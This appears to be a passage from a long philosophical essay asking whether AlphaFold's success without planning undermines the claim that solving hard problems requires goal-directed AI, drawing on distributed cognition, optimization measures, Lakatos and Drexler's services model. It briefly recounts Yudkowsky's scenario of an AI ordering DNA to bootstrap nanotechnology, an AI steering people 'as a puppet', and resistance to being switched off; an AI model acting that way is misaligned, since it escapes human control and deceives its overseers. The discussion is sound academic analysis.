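Battleday and Gershman, two Harvard researchers who study the mind and brain, give the fullest recent version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence for Science* (2024). They divide science into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". In the easy problem, somebody has already specified the inputs, the desired outputs and how to measure the error, and the work is to find a good solution, which can still take a great deal of engineering. The hard problem is to come up with the specification. They write that great scientists are mostly "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems".

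One of their cases is oxygen. In the 1980s Donald Rose and Langley wrote a program, STAHLp, that took two statements from eighteenth-century chemistry as input. One was that mercury consists of its calx (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance chemists thought escaped from burning things. The other was that the calx breaks down into mercury and a colourless gas. Together these imply that the calx contains itself, so the program searched for the smallest correction and produced the statement that mercury takes up the gas when it turns into calx.

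The chemist Antoine Lavoisier had a much harder task. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air took part in chemical reactions, so a gas could not appear in their equations. He had to bring gases into chemistry, develop equipment to measure their densities, and insist that the weights before and after a reaction balance. STAHLp started with that work already done, and with two helpful statements selected from a great many that often contradicted each other.

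Battleday and Gershman put AlphaFold 2 in the same class, since people had specified its inputs, outputs and measure of error. They add that its designers narrowed the original problem, which was to explain how a protein chain folds into its final shape, and asked only for the final shape. This let the designers use deep learning and the evolutionary record, which contains a lot of information about final shapes but little about how proteins reach them. The drawback is that the system has no model of folding.

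This account explains well why the choice of problem mattered, but it gives DeepMind too much credit. Others had already simplified the question DeepMind took on, since the CASP contest had long scored final shapes. Battleday and Gershman also say that scientists usually work on a problem, discover that it is the wrong one and specify it again. DeepMind's own choices, such as checking its predictions against what biologists had learned from real structures, fit this point better.

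In 2024 Battleday and Gershman thought that only people could solve the hard problem, which is finding the problem to work on, though they allowed that a system called the AI Scientist had arguably begun to address it. Research agents have since taken over more of the work. Their distinction between easy and hard problems doesn't depend on that prediction, and it isn't the same as the distinction between planning and not planning. Some problem-finding is plainly consequentialist cognition, as when Demis Hassabis picked protein structure because he expected success there to be useful and measurable. But Battleday and Gershman also say that taste and aesthetic judgement help determine which problems scientists take up. Kepler, for example, had faith in musical proportions, which wasn't really a prediction about where that faith would lead him.

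### What evolution had already done

All these versions divide the credit between people and machines. Yudkowsky's argument about protein folding adds evolution as a third contributor. He has said more than once that AI's success with the problem was predictable. He argues that natural proteins fold reliably and that evolution, by blind trial and error, kept finding new ones that work. It could not have done so if small changes to a protein's sequence had unpredictable effects on its shape. So the relation between sequence and shape must be regular enough for a machine to learn, given enough data and computing power.

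This argument has a gap, because evolution's success shows that the proteins it kept are regular, but not that proteins in general are. Standard simplified versions of the general folding problem are NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems believed to have none. Organisms use only a tiny and unusual selection of the possible chains. A chain that tangled differently each time would be useless to a cell, so natural selection tended to remove it. The surviving proteins are built from a few thousand families of folds and have many parts in common.

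The gap doesn't matter much for predicting AlphaFold's success, because biologists mostly want the structures of proteins that exist. It matters more for deciding what deserves credit for that success. AlphaFold learned to predict structures within a region of possible proteins that billions of years of natural selection had already made orderly. Its success with designed proteins is only a partial exception, because designers mostly stay close to that region.

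The pipeline reply can still be true of everything people did, but a defender who credits all of AlphaFold's success to planning overlooks a contribution that involved no forecasting.

### Who makes the reply about AlphaFold?

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have explicitly published the pipeline reply about AlphaFold. In their accounts of the thermostat and Deep Blue, they separate the machine's work from the engineers', as the reply requires, and Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks about machines doing science from data they are given come close to it. But Battleday and Gershman make the most developed written case that people did the essential part of AlphaFold's work, and they were writing about how to automate science, not defending the planning thesis. The reply as a defense of that thesis is therefore largely a reconstruction of what the thesis's supporters could say.

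Only some earlier versions of this argument apply to AlphaFold. Gillies denied that BACON had discovered anything, but AlphaFold predicts unknown structures. Heeffer charged that BACON's makers set up the data and the rules to give a known answer. That objection fails against AlphaFold for the same reason, and CASP's secret targets would have exposed any such arrangement. It is true, however, that AlphaFold did not choose its own problem or decide what would count as solving it. Langley, Battleday and Gershman would all accept this more modest claim.

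The modest claim does not show that people planned any part of the pipeline. People can supply a problem by noticing something, inheriting a question from their teachers or having unusual tastes. The human part supports the planning thesis only if it includes choices that people made because they predicted where each option would lead. DeepMind made such a choice when it abandoned its first design because it judged that the design would never be accurate enough for biologists. Lavoisier's decision that air belonged in chemistry is much harder to describe that way.

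## Can a goal belong to a whole pipeline of people and machines?

We can say that people did the planning behind AlphaFold only if we can tell which of the many people and machines involved had the goal. Philosophers and social scientists who study teamwork disagree about whether such distinctions are possible when a group produces something together. Some treat a ship's crew or a physics experiment as a single thinking system. If the AlphaFold pipeline was such a system, the planning may have belonged to the whole pipeline rather than to the people or the network alone.

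### A crew that computes

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, a civilian scientist working for the US Navy, began studying how sailors navigate. He meant to study how individuals think, and realised only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking the team shared. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) therefore treats the navigation team and its instruments as one "cognitive and computational system". Researchers call this approach distributed cognition.

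His main example is the fix cycle, the procedure for finding the ship's position near land. Toon (2014), in *Friends at last?*, sets out the steps:

1. In the pilothouse, the plotter and the bearing recorder choose landmarks and pass their names to two sailors, one on each side of the ship.
2. Each sailor finds a landmark through an alidade, a sight lined up with a compass scale, and reports its direction.
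3. The recorder writes the directions in a log.
4. The plotter sets each direction on a protractor with a long arm, and draws a line on the chart.

If a lighthouse lies due north of a ship and a water tower lies due east, the ship is on a line running south from the lighthouse and on another running west from the tower. It must be where the two lines cross. One sailor can measure the bearings with an alidade while another plots them on the chart, and neither needs to see what the other is looking at.

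Hutchins concluded that a group can have abilities that nobody could predict from knowing its members, because they depend on how the group is organised. He said that describing the team in the language of computation was "not a metaphorical extension at all". Sailors act as a computer's buffer does when they hold telephone messages until the listener is free. On one voyage, a chief told a sailor to watch the depth gauge and report when the water became shallower than 20 fathoms. Hutchins compared the sailor to a daemon, a program that waits for a condition and then sends a signal.

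Smith could do this without knowing why 20 fathoms mattered, provided that whoever chose the figure knew. Toon points out more generally that Hutchins's kind of analysis shows how a team carries out a computation, but not why anyone wants it done. In *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Vaesen summarizes Hutchins's view as being that the captain may set the goals, but the whole system navigates. So even if a whole team does the thinking, the goal can come from one person.

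The team as a whole passes the behaviourist test for wanting. Hutchins describes crew members keeping information moving despite a range of possible disruptions, so they can still work out the ship's position. But this doesn't show who planned ahead.

### Who knows what an experiment has found?

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina goes further than Hutchins in crediting the whole. In *Epistemic cultures*, she compares molecular biology, where individual researchers are still the ones who know things, with high-energy physics, where she argues the experiment itself has taken their place. In *How Superorganisms Change*, she likens such experiments to superorganisms. She thinks that when physicists fix the technology and select the groups early on, they largely settle whether others will accept the result. After that, other physicists cannot ignore it, whatever it turns out to be. CASP similarly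 got researchers to agree on a test before anyone had a method that could pass it.

If the AlphaFold pipeline was like one of these experiments, then the pipeline as a whole found the structures, and the reply gives the people in it too much credit.

The philosopher Ronald Giere accepted distributed cognition, and his main case was the Hubble Space Telescope. He counted the telescope and its staff as one cognitive system because detectors, computers and relay satellites all process the signal before anyone sees a picture, and nobody could make the pictures without them. But Giere (2006), in *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems*, argues that the people are the only sources of agency in such a system. Someone with a desktop computer can multiply ten-digit numbers far faster than they could alone, yet it would be odd to say that the person and the computer together had forgotten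 the answer, or regretted forgetting it.

Giere's position is close to the pipeline reply, because it lets machines share the thinking but keeps agency with people. Vaesen thinks it is unstable. He divides the telescope's work into capturing data, sending them to Earth, making them readable and turning them into knowledge. If only people can know things, the last step happens in a scientist's head and is the whole task of producing knowledge. But one component of a system shouldn't do the system's whole task, just as no part of a watch keeps time by itself. Vaesen concludes that there are two systems, an instrument that supplies data and a scientist who produces knowledge from them. The scientist depends on the telescope, but that doesn't make them one system, since we also depend on the sun to see and don't count it as part of our minds.

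Vaesen's argument relied on treating people and instruments as equals in a distributed system. Giere replied in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that he rejected this principle and that Vaesen had misread it.

Vaesen's objection is weaker against goals than against knowledge. On Giere's view, a scientist gains knowledge at the end, by accepting a result, so that is a natural place to divide the process. But a captain's decision to enter port guides the crew's work from the first bearing, even if he never touches the chart. Similarly, DeepMind's researchers could supply the purpose of a calculation they did not do themselves.

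Giere's definition of a cognitive system is also very broad, covering anything that helps to produce an output such as knowledge. Toon notes that this can include distant galaxies whose gravity acts as a lens for the Hubble telescope. So counting AlphaFold as part of a cognitive system wouldn't show that it shared in the goal.

### Walkers, planners and a piano

People crossing a university lawn tend to follow trails that others have worn, because walking on them is easier, but they also like short cuts. The shortest network of trails connecting all the buildings is hard to calculate, yet under the right conditions the walkers' trails come close to it. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone argued that the walkers solve this problem as a group, although no individual walker has ever thought about it.

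Ludwig disagrees in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* Suppose university planners worked out how visible the trails should be, and how quickly they should fade, so that walkers would produce a short network. Then the planners solved the problem. If nobody planned anything, nobody solved a problem, because any pattern of trails would satisfy some goal that somebody might have had. Similarly, someone who stumbles on a chest of treasure while out walking has not solved the problem of how to pay off the mortgage.

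Most crystallographers were like the walkers, because they measured proteins for their own reasons. Helen Berman was more like a planner, because she set up the archive partly in the hope that it would help people predict protein structures. DeepMind's researchers were like planners who arrive later and find a use for trails that already exist.

Ludwig also explains how a group can do something without being an extra agent. "We lifted the piano" means that there was a single event, the piano going up, and each of us helped bring it about. For a group to act together intentionally, its members must also intend to act together under a shared plan. DeepMind's team met this condition, but the people in the whole pipeline did not, since they worked decades apart and many had never heard of each other's aims.

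He points out that a group who lifted a piano together isn't necessarily an agent, even though a person who lifted it alone would have been one. Similarly, a single AI that did everything in the AlphaFold pipeline, from choosing the problem to using the answers, might have had to plan, but it doesn't follow that the pipeline as a whole had a plan.

### Knowledge that nobody has

Nobody has checked most of the structures in AlphaFold's database in a laboratory, but biologists use them anyway. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether these predictions count as scientific knowledge. She sets out three claims that all seem reasonable but cannot all be true:

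- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that science knows.
- Science cannot know something that is inaccessible to every human being.

Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the theory behind the prediction. A guru with a good record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries would lack scientific knowledge of them. AlphaFold seems similar to the guru, since nobody can state the principle behind its predictions. Zakharova gives up the third claim. She assumes that AlphaFold embodies a general principle of protein folding, and argues that science can know this principle even though no scientist does.

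For this she uses the philosopher Alexander Bird's account of collective knowledge. On his account, a result can count as known even if nobody has it in mind, as long as it takes the form of a proposition, something such as peer review filters out errors, and it feeds into further work. Bird himself draws on distributed cognition in *When is There a Group that Knows?*

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that AlphaFold embodies a general principle. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, kept placing ATP in a pocket after researchers had blocked it, which looks more like reliance on familiar examples. *Of opaque oracles* uses AlphaFold 2 to argue that depending on opaque AI in science raises no new problem for theories of how people gain knowledge from each other.

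Even if Zakharova is right about knowledge, her argument does not show that the pipeline has a goal. Bird's conditions concern what a result is like and how people use it, not whether anyone was trying to get it. Science could collectively know 200 million structures without having had the goal of finding most of them. Zakharova comes closest to discussing goals when she argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle effectively drives research, because it affects which structures scientists investigate further. But a weather forecast also affects when farmers cut their hay, and it has no goals.

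### Where to draw the box

In the forum discussion of Soares's 2023 argument about wanting, several people asked what was supposed to do the wanting. One critic imagined asking a language model how to get some result despite the latest obstacles, then connecting its answers to equipment that could act on them. The whole system would want the result in the behaviourist sense, because it would keep working towards it, even though the model would only be answering questions.

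Another participant suggested drawing a box around part of a system and looking at what goes in and comes out. We may find nothing that looks like wanting if the box contains only the model, but we may find a system that pursues a goal if it also contains the software that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step. In the simplest case, a calculator has no goal of its own even when it is part of a machine that steers towards something.

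AlphaFold fits this description when a researcher uses it to design a protein with a chosen shape. Replacing AlphaFold with another accurate predictor doesn't change the shape being sought, but choosing a different target does, even if AlphaFold stays the same. The goal is therefore in the target, which the researcher supplied.

Someone defending Soares replied that an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals of its own, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. The small box would then contain a goal too. The box argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a system can pursue a goal when one of its components doesn't. AlphaFold answers a single kind of question, so it is a poor test of a claim about AIs that answer varied ones.

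Another participant doubted that anyone could yet say precisely how a tool differs from an agent, and compared the problem to defining life. This doubt may be justified in general, but the protein-design case is clear enough to judge without a definition.

### Measuring the shares in bits

If both people and machines contributed, it would help to know how much each did. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a process steers towards what it prefers. First rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst. Then find what fraction of them are at least as good as the actual outcome, $x$, and convert this fraction into bits:

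$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, gives the example of getting the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight outcomes, or a quarter, are at least that good. Each bit halves the possibilities, so this counts as 2 bits of optimisation.

For a chain of 100 amino acids with three possible positions each, picking the right shape takes $100 \times \log_2 3$, or about 158 bits. If Demis Hassabis had chosen protein structure from a list of 1,000 scientific problems, that choice would have taken $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. On these figures, the network did about 16 times as much narrowing down as Hassabis.

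The result depends heavily on which possibilities we count. The numbers in this table are illustrative, except for the last row, which uses John Jumper's rough figures.

| What someone or something picks out | Bits |
|---|---|
| One exact shape out of $3^{100}$ | 158 |
| Any of a million shapes close enough to the right one | 139 |
| One family of folds out of 4,000 | 12 |
| One research problem out of 1,000 | 10 |
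| 18 good design ideas, if one idea in ten is good | 60 |

If we start from the families of folds that evolution has kept, AlphaFold's share falls from 158 bits to about 12, though this covers only the general shape. The 60 bits for the design ideas are probably too low, because they count only the choice among ideas experts already thought worth trying, and most random changes to a program would be far worse. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that deciding what would have happened by default is essentially the entire problem, and the table supports this.

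We also have to decide whether to count bits once for the whole program or once for each prediction. At 158 bits each, all of AlphaFold's published predictions would come to about 32 billion bits. Yudkowsky discusses the same difficulty with Deep Blue, whose programmers had to write the program only once, though it had to search for good moves in every game. He says that people who can see how an obvious program produces many answers will find the answers together no more impressive than writing the program.

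Bits also don't measure effort. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, but both are equally easy to press. Similarly, a biologist who downloads a structure from AlphaFold's database brings about the same 158-bit result as the network that calculated it.

Above all, the measure does not show who had the goal. A real protein also settles into one shape out of $3^{100}$ when it folds in a cell, so it scores the same 158 bits without aiming at anything. Any sequence of thirty coin tosses would score 30 bits if somebody had ranked it first. Yudkowsky's method requires a ranking before we can count any bits, and he warns that we should credit a system with preferences only if this helps us predict what it does. AlphaFold's predictions are usually ranked by how close they are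 to the measured structure. People chose that ranking, and it would be the same if the network had done all of the narrowing down.

### Which goal, and whose?

Giere and Ludwig support the pipeline reply, as long as it is about particular people. Both allow a group to achieve something that no member could achieve alone, and neither treats the group as another agent with its own goals. Knorr Cetina undercuts the reply, because if the experiment takes the place of the individual, we can't credit the achievement to the people and treat the rest as equipment. But her argument is about who knows a result, so someone could accept it and still think that people chose what to look for. Hutchins's account is compatible with the reply but doesn't establish it.

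The box argument shows that the question has no clear answer until we say which goal we mean. Berman, the crystallographers and DeepMind's researchers had different goals, and the AlphaFold pipeline never had a leader to set a single goal for all of them.

The whole field may still have wanted accurate predictions in the behaviourist sense, since it would probably have reached them eventually even if DeepMind had given up in 2018. But CASP let the field advance largely by trial and error, so the field's persistence is poor evidence of consequentialist cognition. DeepMind's decision to abandon its first design is much better evidence.

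## Does the human contribution rescue the claim about planning?

The planning thesis is about systems that can solve sufficiently hard problems, but it doesn't define "system." The word could mean a trained network, a whole pipeline of people and machines, or a machine working without people, and AlphaFold has different implications for the thesis in each case.

| Claim | Does AlphaFold refute it? | Does the pipeline reply save it? |
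|---|---|---|
| Every sufficiently capable component plans | Yes, if structure prediction was hard enough | No, because the reply grants that the network does not plan |
| Every pipeline that solves a hard problem includes planning somewhere | No | Yes, because people planned |
| Any system that solves hard problems without people must plan | No, because AlphaFold had people's help | It was never in danger |

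The claim about pipelines is the easiest to defend, but it does not support conclusions about a machine working alone.

### Planning in every component

Few people, if any, seem to believe that every capable component plans. Barnett and Gillen grant that an AI can do useful work without being dangerous, but they say that such an AI could not dramatically speed up research because it would lack the skills to design new experiments, work out new theories, invent concepts, and see patterns in data and draw the right conclusions.

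AlphaFold has a narrow version of the last of these skills, since it extracts far more information from related sequences than biologists could. Barnett and Gillen probably had something broader in mind, but a system that doesn't plan can evidently find patterns in data better than any expert can. AlphaFold is not evidence that such a system could surpass experts at the other three skills.

### Planning somewhere in the pipeline

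DeepMind's decision to abandon its first design is enough to show that the AlphaFold pipeline included planning. But natural selection shows that the broader claim, that every successful pipeline includes planning, is either false or close to empty.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online resource for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes machines inside living cells. ATP synthase uses a flow of protons to turn a rotor. Kinesin hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells, taking up to 200 steps a second. Natural selection produced both, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that it "doesn't plan". If making a molecular motor counts as solving a hard problem, natural selection solved one without planning at any stage of the pipeline.

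A defender could answer that natural selection didn't solve a problem because nobody had set it one, as Ludwig argues about the walkers and their trails. But this definition requires every solved problem to have been set by somebody, usually because they hoped for something from the solution. We would then find planning in every pipeline because of how we had defined a problem.

This version of the thesis also does not support the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, because Demis Hassabis's planning gives AlphaFold no reason to resist being switched off.

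### Planning without people

People were involved at every stage of AlphaFold, so it doesn't show whether a machine working without people would have to plan.

Natural selection is a better test, since it operated without people. Yudkowsky noticed its resemblance to planning long before AlphaFold. His 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, quoted in a comment on *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, says that natural selection "sort-of reasons consequentially", but only by depending on what actually happens. It cannot imagine how a design would turn out, so it can reject a bad design only after that design has existed and failed.

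The obvious defence is that natural selection is extremely slow. If a mutation raises an organism's reproductive success by a fraction $s$, the number of generations it takes to spread through a population of $N$ is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

This gives the 768 generations that If Anyone Builds It quotes for a population of 100,000 and an advantage of 3 per cent, which is large for a mutation. At twenty years a generation, that is about 15,000 years for one improvement. Such a mutation also has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all.

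Natural selection also has trouble with improvements that need several changes at once. Suppose five genes are useful only in combination, and each is present in a tenth of the population. Only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, and its offspring will probably lose the combination. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its larynx runs down the neck and back up. Rerouting it would take several changes that are useless separately, so it has stayed about fifteen feet long.

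A planner can cross such a gap by accepting worse results for a while, as DeepMind's team did when they rebuilt AlphaFold. So the claim becomes more plausible with a time limit: any system that solves hard problems without people, and soon enough to be useful to them, must plan.

This version of the claim also assumes that each trial is slow. A computer can run through generations far faster than animals can, so blind trial and error might be fast enough if each trial were quick. Checking a formula against a table of numbers takes almost no time, whereas testing a drug in patients can take years. The claim is therefore much stronger for medicine than for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and reliably. AI agents that choose their own research questions will be a more direct test of it than AlphaFold.

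### What Yudkowsky had said beforehand

If defenders of the thesis had said before AlphaFold that a system without goals could succeed on data people had gathered, the pipeline reply would look like part of their theory, but it looks more like an excuse if they said so only afterwards.

The closest statement comes from a written conversation in September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, which Soares moderated. Ngo thought people might build AIs that understood the world much better than humans do but were far less inclined to pursue goals in it. His example was an AI trained to prove theorems. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He thought a mathematician built like a language model would need some outer framework to direct its search.

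But he granted that such a machine might become superhuman at formal proof without being an agent. He also said his view of intelligence did not rule out a "shallow mind" that proved the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, with a huge number of memorised patterns. So by then, at least, he did not think every capable component had to plan.

Yudkowsky thought science was harder to separate from planning. Scientists form hypotheses about the real world, and usually they also have to design experiments. To do so, they search for an arrangement of equipment whose results would distinguish one hypothesis from another, which is consequentialist cognition by any definition. Ngo suggested that an AI might learn from something like a file of particle collider results. Yudkowsky agreed that asking an AI only to analyse the results of a collider that others had built and operated would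 be "a structural step down" from asking it to do science.

AlphaFold did almost exactly this with protein structures. Yudkowsky did not draw the comparison, and he mentioned AlphaFold 2 in the same conversation as an example of DeepMind's more complicated designs. The conversation took place about nine months after the 2020 CASP results, so his remarks did not predict them.

He also gave a warning that the pipeline reply leaves out: even an AI that only ever saw other people's data might become an active scientist internally, if that were a simple way of getting good answers. He compared this to how a system built to drive red cars would be very nearly able to drive blue ones. Nothing known about AlphaFold suggests that this happened. Its training rewarded accurate structures for one kind of molecule, which may have been too narrow a task for the warning to apply.

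Yudkowsky also said it would have very much surprised him, and changed his mind, to learn that problems he thought were about searching for an input whose result scores well were not search problems. Protein folding had looked like such a problem. Programs such as Rosetta generated possible shapes, estimated the energy of each, and looked for the lowest. AlphaFold 2 mostly predicts the shape directly. A defender of his view can reply that the search happened earlier, during training and while researchers tried one design after another. That is a fair description, but it means that the component that solves each new protein mostly doesn't search, and gradient descent doesn't plan either.

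Yudkowsky's best-known earlier remarks on protein folding are in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2006). He imagined an AI that thinks far faster than people and works out how proteins fold, well enough to design new ones for particular jobs. It orders the DNA from laboratories, gets somebody to mix the products, and has primitive nanotechnology about a week later. This AI plans, but Yudkowsky did not claim that only a planner could have solved the folding problem. The story also requires designing new proteins, which is harder than predicting the shapes of existing ones.

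He later cited AlphaFold in support of his view. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, from 2022, he recalled critics asking how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and said this objection had become less common since AlphaFold 2. He was right that the problem was tractable. But the first system to solve it was nothing like the one in his story, and anyone who cites AlphaFold as evidence of what a powerful mind could do should also mention that solving the problem took much less than a powerful mind.

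So parts of the reply are old. By 2008 Yudkowsky was already separating the work of Deep Blue's programmers from the work of the machine, and he had never thought that everything effective must plan. But none of these earlier texts uses the distinction to predict that a system without goals would solve a major scientific problem.

### Every scientist inherits something

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Fermat had stated the problem in the seventeenth century, and other mathematicians had shown that a result about certain curves would settle it. If AlphaFold did not solve the protein problem because other people supplied the problem and the material, then Wiles did not solve his either, and neither has any other scientist. This standard would also weaken the planning thesis, because Barnett and Gillen use Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a hard task, and it would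 no longer be clear who had done it.

The best answer is to ask who dealt with the obstacles that came up afterwards, rather than who inherited what. In 1993 a colleague checking Wiles's proof found a gap in it. Wiles spent about a year on the repair, with help from his former student Richard Taylor, and eventually succeeded by returning to a method he had given up on. Nobody gave him that step. He found it because he was trying to reach a result and looked for another route when one failed.

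Barnett and Gillen give a similar example, that of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who explained how nerves carry signals. Somebody else had noticed that some squid have extremely large nerve fibres. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out that such a fibre was wide enough to put an electrode inside, which would let them measure the voltage across its membrane.

When AlphaFold gets a protein with too few known relatives, it returns a structure with a low confidence score. It doesn't look for more sequences or request a laboratory measurement. The biologist who reads the score decides whether to do either.

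This also helps with cases where a person fetches the data but the machine decides what to fetch. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI that tells people which facts or skills it needs next. They write that if the people don't understand the problem well enough to disagree, the AI is effectively directing its own learning and using the human "as a puppet". Such people would supply the data, as crystallographers did for AlphaFold, but the machine would do the planning. The planner is whoever chose the data because of what it would make possible, and for AlphaFold that was always a person.

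I think this answer works for the clear cases, but it narrows the pipeline reply. Defenders of that reply now have to point to particular decisions, such as DeepMind's rebuild or the extra six months of work after the team compared its predictions with published papers. They can't rely on the size of the Protein Data Bank or the age of the problem, because Wiles inherited centuries of mathematics and still did the hard part himself.

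The answer also groups some human work with AlphaFold's. A technician who runs the same test on a thousand samples may never meet an obstacle that calls for a new plan. The volunteers who found Kepler's law in Simon's laboratory started with a table that somebody had prepared, as BACON did. This seems right to me, because people can do valuable scientific work without planning much of it. But it means the difference is one of degree.

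### Weather forecasting as a test

A defender can make the reply testable by stating it as a rule: systems that don't plan solve hard scientific problems only where people have supplied both the data and an evaluator. AI weather forecasting is a fair test because it has been very successful and nobody devised the rule to explain it.

The main training data come from ERA5, an archive that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produced. Weather observations are patchy, so the centre ran a physics-based model of the atmosphere over past decades and repeatedly corrected it to fit the available observations. This process, called reanalysis, gave hourly estimates of wind, temperature and pressure across the globe back to 1940.

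DeepMind trained GraphCast (2023) on 39 years of this archive. The model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its prediction as the new starting point, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. The loss function compares each predicted state with the one in the archive.

A weather model is in one respect a better test than AlphaFold, because it predicts the future, as a planner must. But it doesn't choose between actions or rank outcomes, so it does only part of what consequentialist cognition requires.

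DeepMind's hurricane model learned from reanalysis data and from records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and in that first season DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than both the leading physics-based models and the center's own official forecasts. In DeepMind's tests on earlier storms, the model's five-day predictions of a storm's path were about as accurate as a leading physics-based model's predictions for three and a half days ahead.

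The rule passes this test. People built the archive, and the actual weather showed whether a forecast was right. People also did the part that looks most like active science, flying aircraft into hurricanes and dropping instruments where forecasters most need measurements.

Passing gives the rule little support, however. A network that learns from examples needs those examples and some measure of error to reduce, so someone who thought planning had nothing to do with solving hard problems would expect AI to succeed in exactly the same places. To break the rule, a system would have to solve a hard problem without planning, without data from people and without any standard of success that people had set. Nobody knows how to train such a system, and hardly anyone expects to see one.

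The 2025 season also shows that human involvement doesn't always improve the result. Forecasters consult several models before writing the official forecast, but the single model predicted storm paths more accurately than they did. The forecasters were predicting rather than planning, so this doesn't count against the pipeline reply.

### Repairs that predict and repairs that absorb

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a theory from an awkward fact, and in a 1970 essay he proposed a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. Good repairs also predict new things that people would not otherwise expect, and some of those predictions turn out to be true. He called a line of research progressive if it develops this way, and degenerating if its repairs only accommodate failures after they happen.

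Astronomy has good examples. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. That repair also made a prediction, but Vulcan does not exist.

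Lakatos also imagined an astronomer who never gives up. When nobody can find the planet he has proposed, he says a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, he says a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each suggestion is testable, but if all of them fail and he keeps making more, he is only protecting his theory.

Saying that people planned somewhere in the AlphaFold pipeline resembles the worst kind of repair because it makes no particular prediction. Whatever a machine achieves next, somebody will have built it for a reason. AI weather forecasting doesn't support the repair either, because it would have been just as likely if the planning thesis were false. This is so even though it meets the condition Lakatos came to accept, that a fact already known can support a repair if nobody used it in making the repair.

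The claim about machines working without people predicts that as people stop choosing problems, noticing failures and deciding what to measure next, either the results should get much worse or whatever replaces the people should turn out to plan. Somebody who thinks planning is unnecessary would expect neither. Because it makes a new prediction, the claim is the kind of repair to a theory that Lakatos's standard allows, like Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune, which was found, and Vulcan, which was not. AlphaFold cannot show whether this prediction is correct.

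Barnett and Gillen make a second prediction, about speed. They argue that varied projects have many bottlenecks, so when one is removed, the next limits the pace. If people still do a fraction $h$ of the original work at their old pace, the project can go at most $1/h$ times as fast. Suppose a ten-year project includes four years of measuring protein structures. If AlphaFold did that part instantly, six years would remain, and the project would be about 1.7 times as fast. The thirtyfold speed-up that Barnett and Gillen have in mind would leave people only four months of work. They conclude that a system this fast would have to deal with nearly every kind of bottleneck itself. If tools that do not plan sped up a large, varied project thirtyfold, that would therefore be strong evidence against their argument.

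Whenever a machine without goals solved a famous problem, defenders could still protect the claim by saying that the problem was not "sufficiently" hard. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the broader complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. (This is Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, not the Peter Barnett who wrote with Gillen.) Yudkowsky's remark to Ngo that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out" seems to support this complaint, but he was talking about what is possible in principle. His predictions concern what people are likely to build with current methods.

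The complaint is too strong, because Yudkowsky and Soares have partly committed themselves. They offer hedged guesses that ageing is more likely than cancer to need a planner, and cancer more likely than Alzheimer's disease, and they ranked these problems before anyone had solved them. If a system as passive as AlphaFold produced a treatment for ageing from existing data, they could not easily say that the problem had been too simple.

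## Are powerful parts without goals enough?

If a system as passive as AlphaFold produced a treatment for ageing, that would count against the planning thesis. It would also be good news, because people could set the goals themselves and use machines only for their ability. Several researchers want to build advanced AI this way. Their proposals differ in how much planning they leave to the machines, and some could work even if the planning thesis is true.

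### Plans on request

Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher, suggested in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and in a 200-page report the following year that advanced AI might be a growing collection of services rather than a single mind. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which might handle puns across hundreds of languages but would still be a translation app. Drexler accepted that people would build agents, but he called them one class of product, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*).

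Translation takes little planning, but developing a drug takes a lot. Drexler later proposed what he calls the open agency model for such projects. In a drug programme it might work like this:

1. People state the aim, the budget and the limits.
2. Generative models, which produce varied outputs on request as chatbots do, write many different plans.
3. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use their comments to choose one.
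4. Separate systems carry out the plan in small steps, each with its own schedule and budget.
5. Further systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan.

Drexler stresses that a very capable model could fill any of the roles in this division of labour. Unlike AlphaFold, the models that write the plans have to predict the results of different actions. So Drexler's scheme could work even if the planning thesis is true, provided that a model can plan towards somebody else's aim without adopting it.

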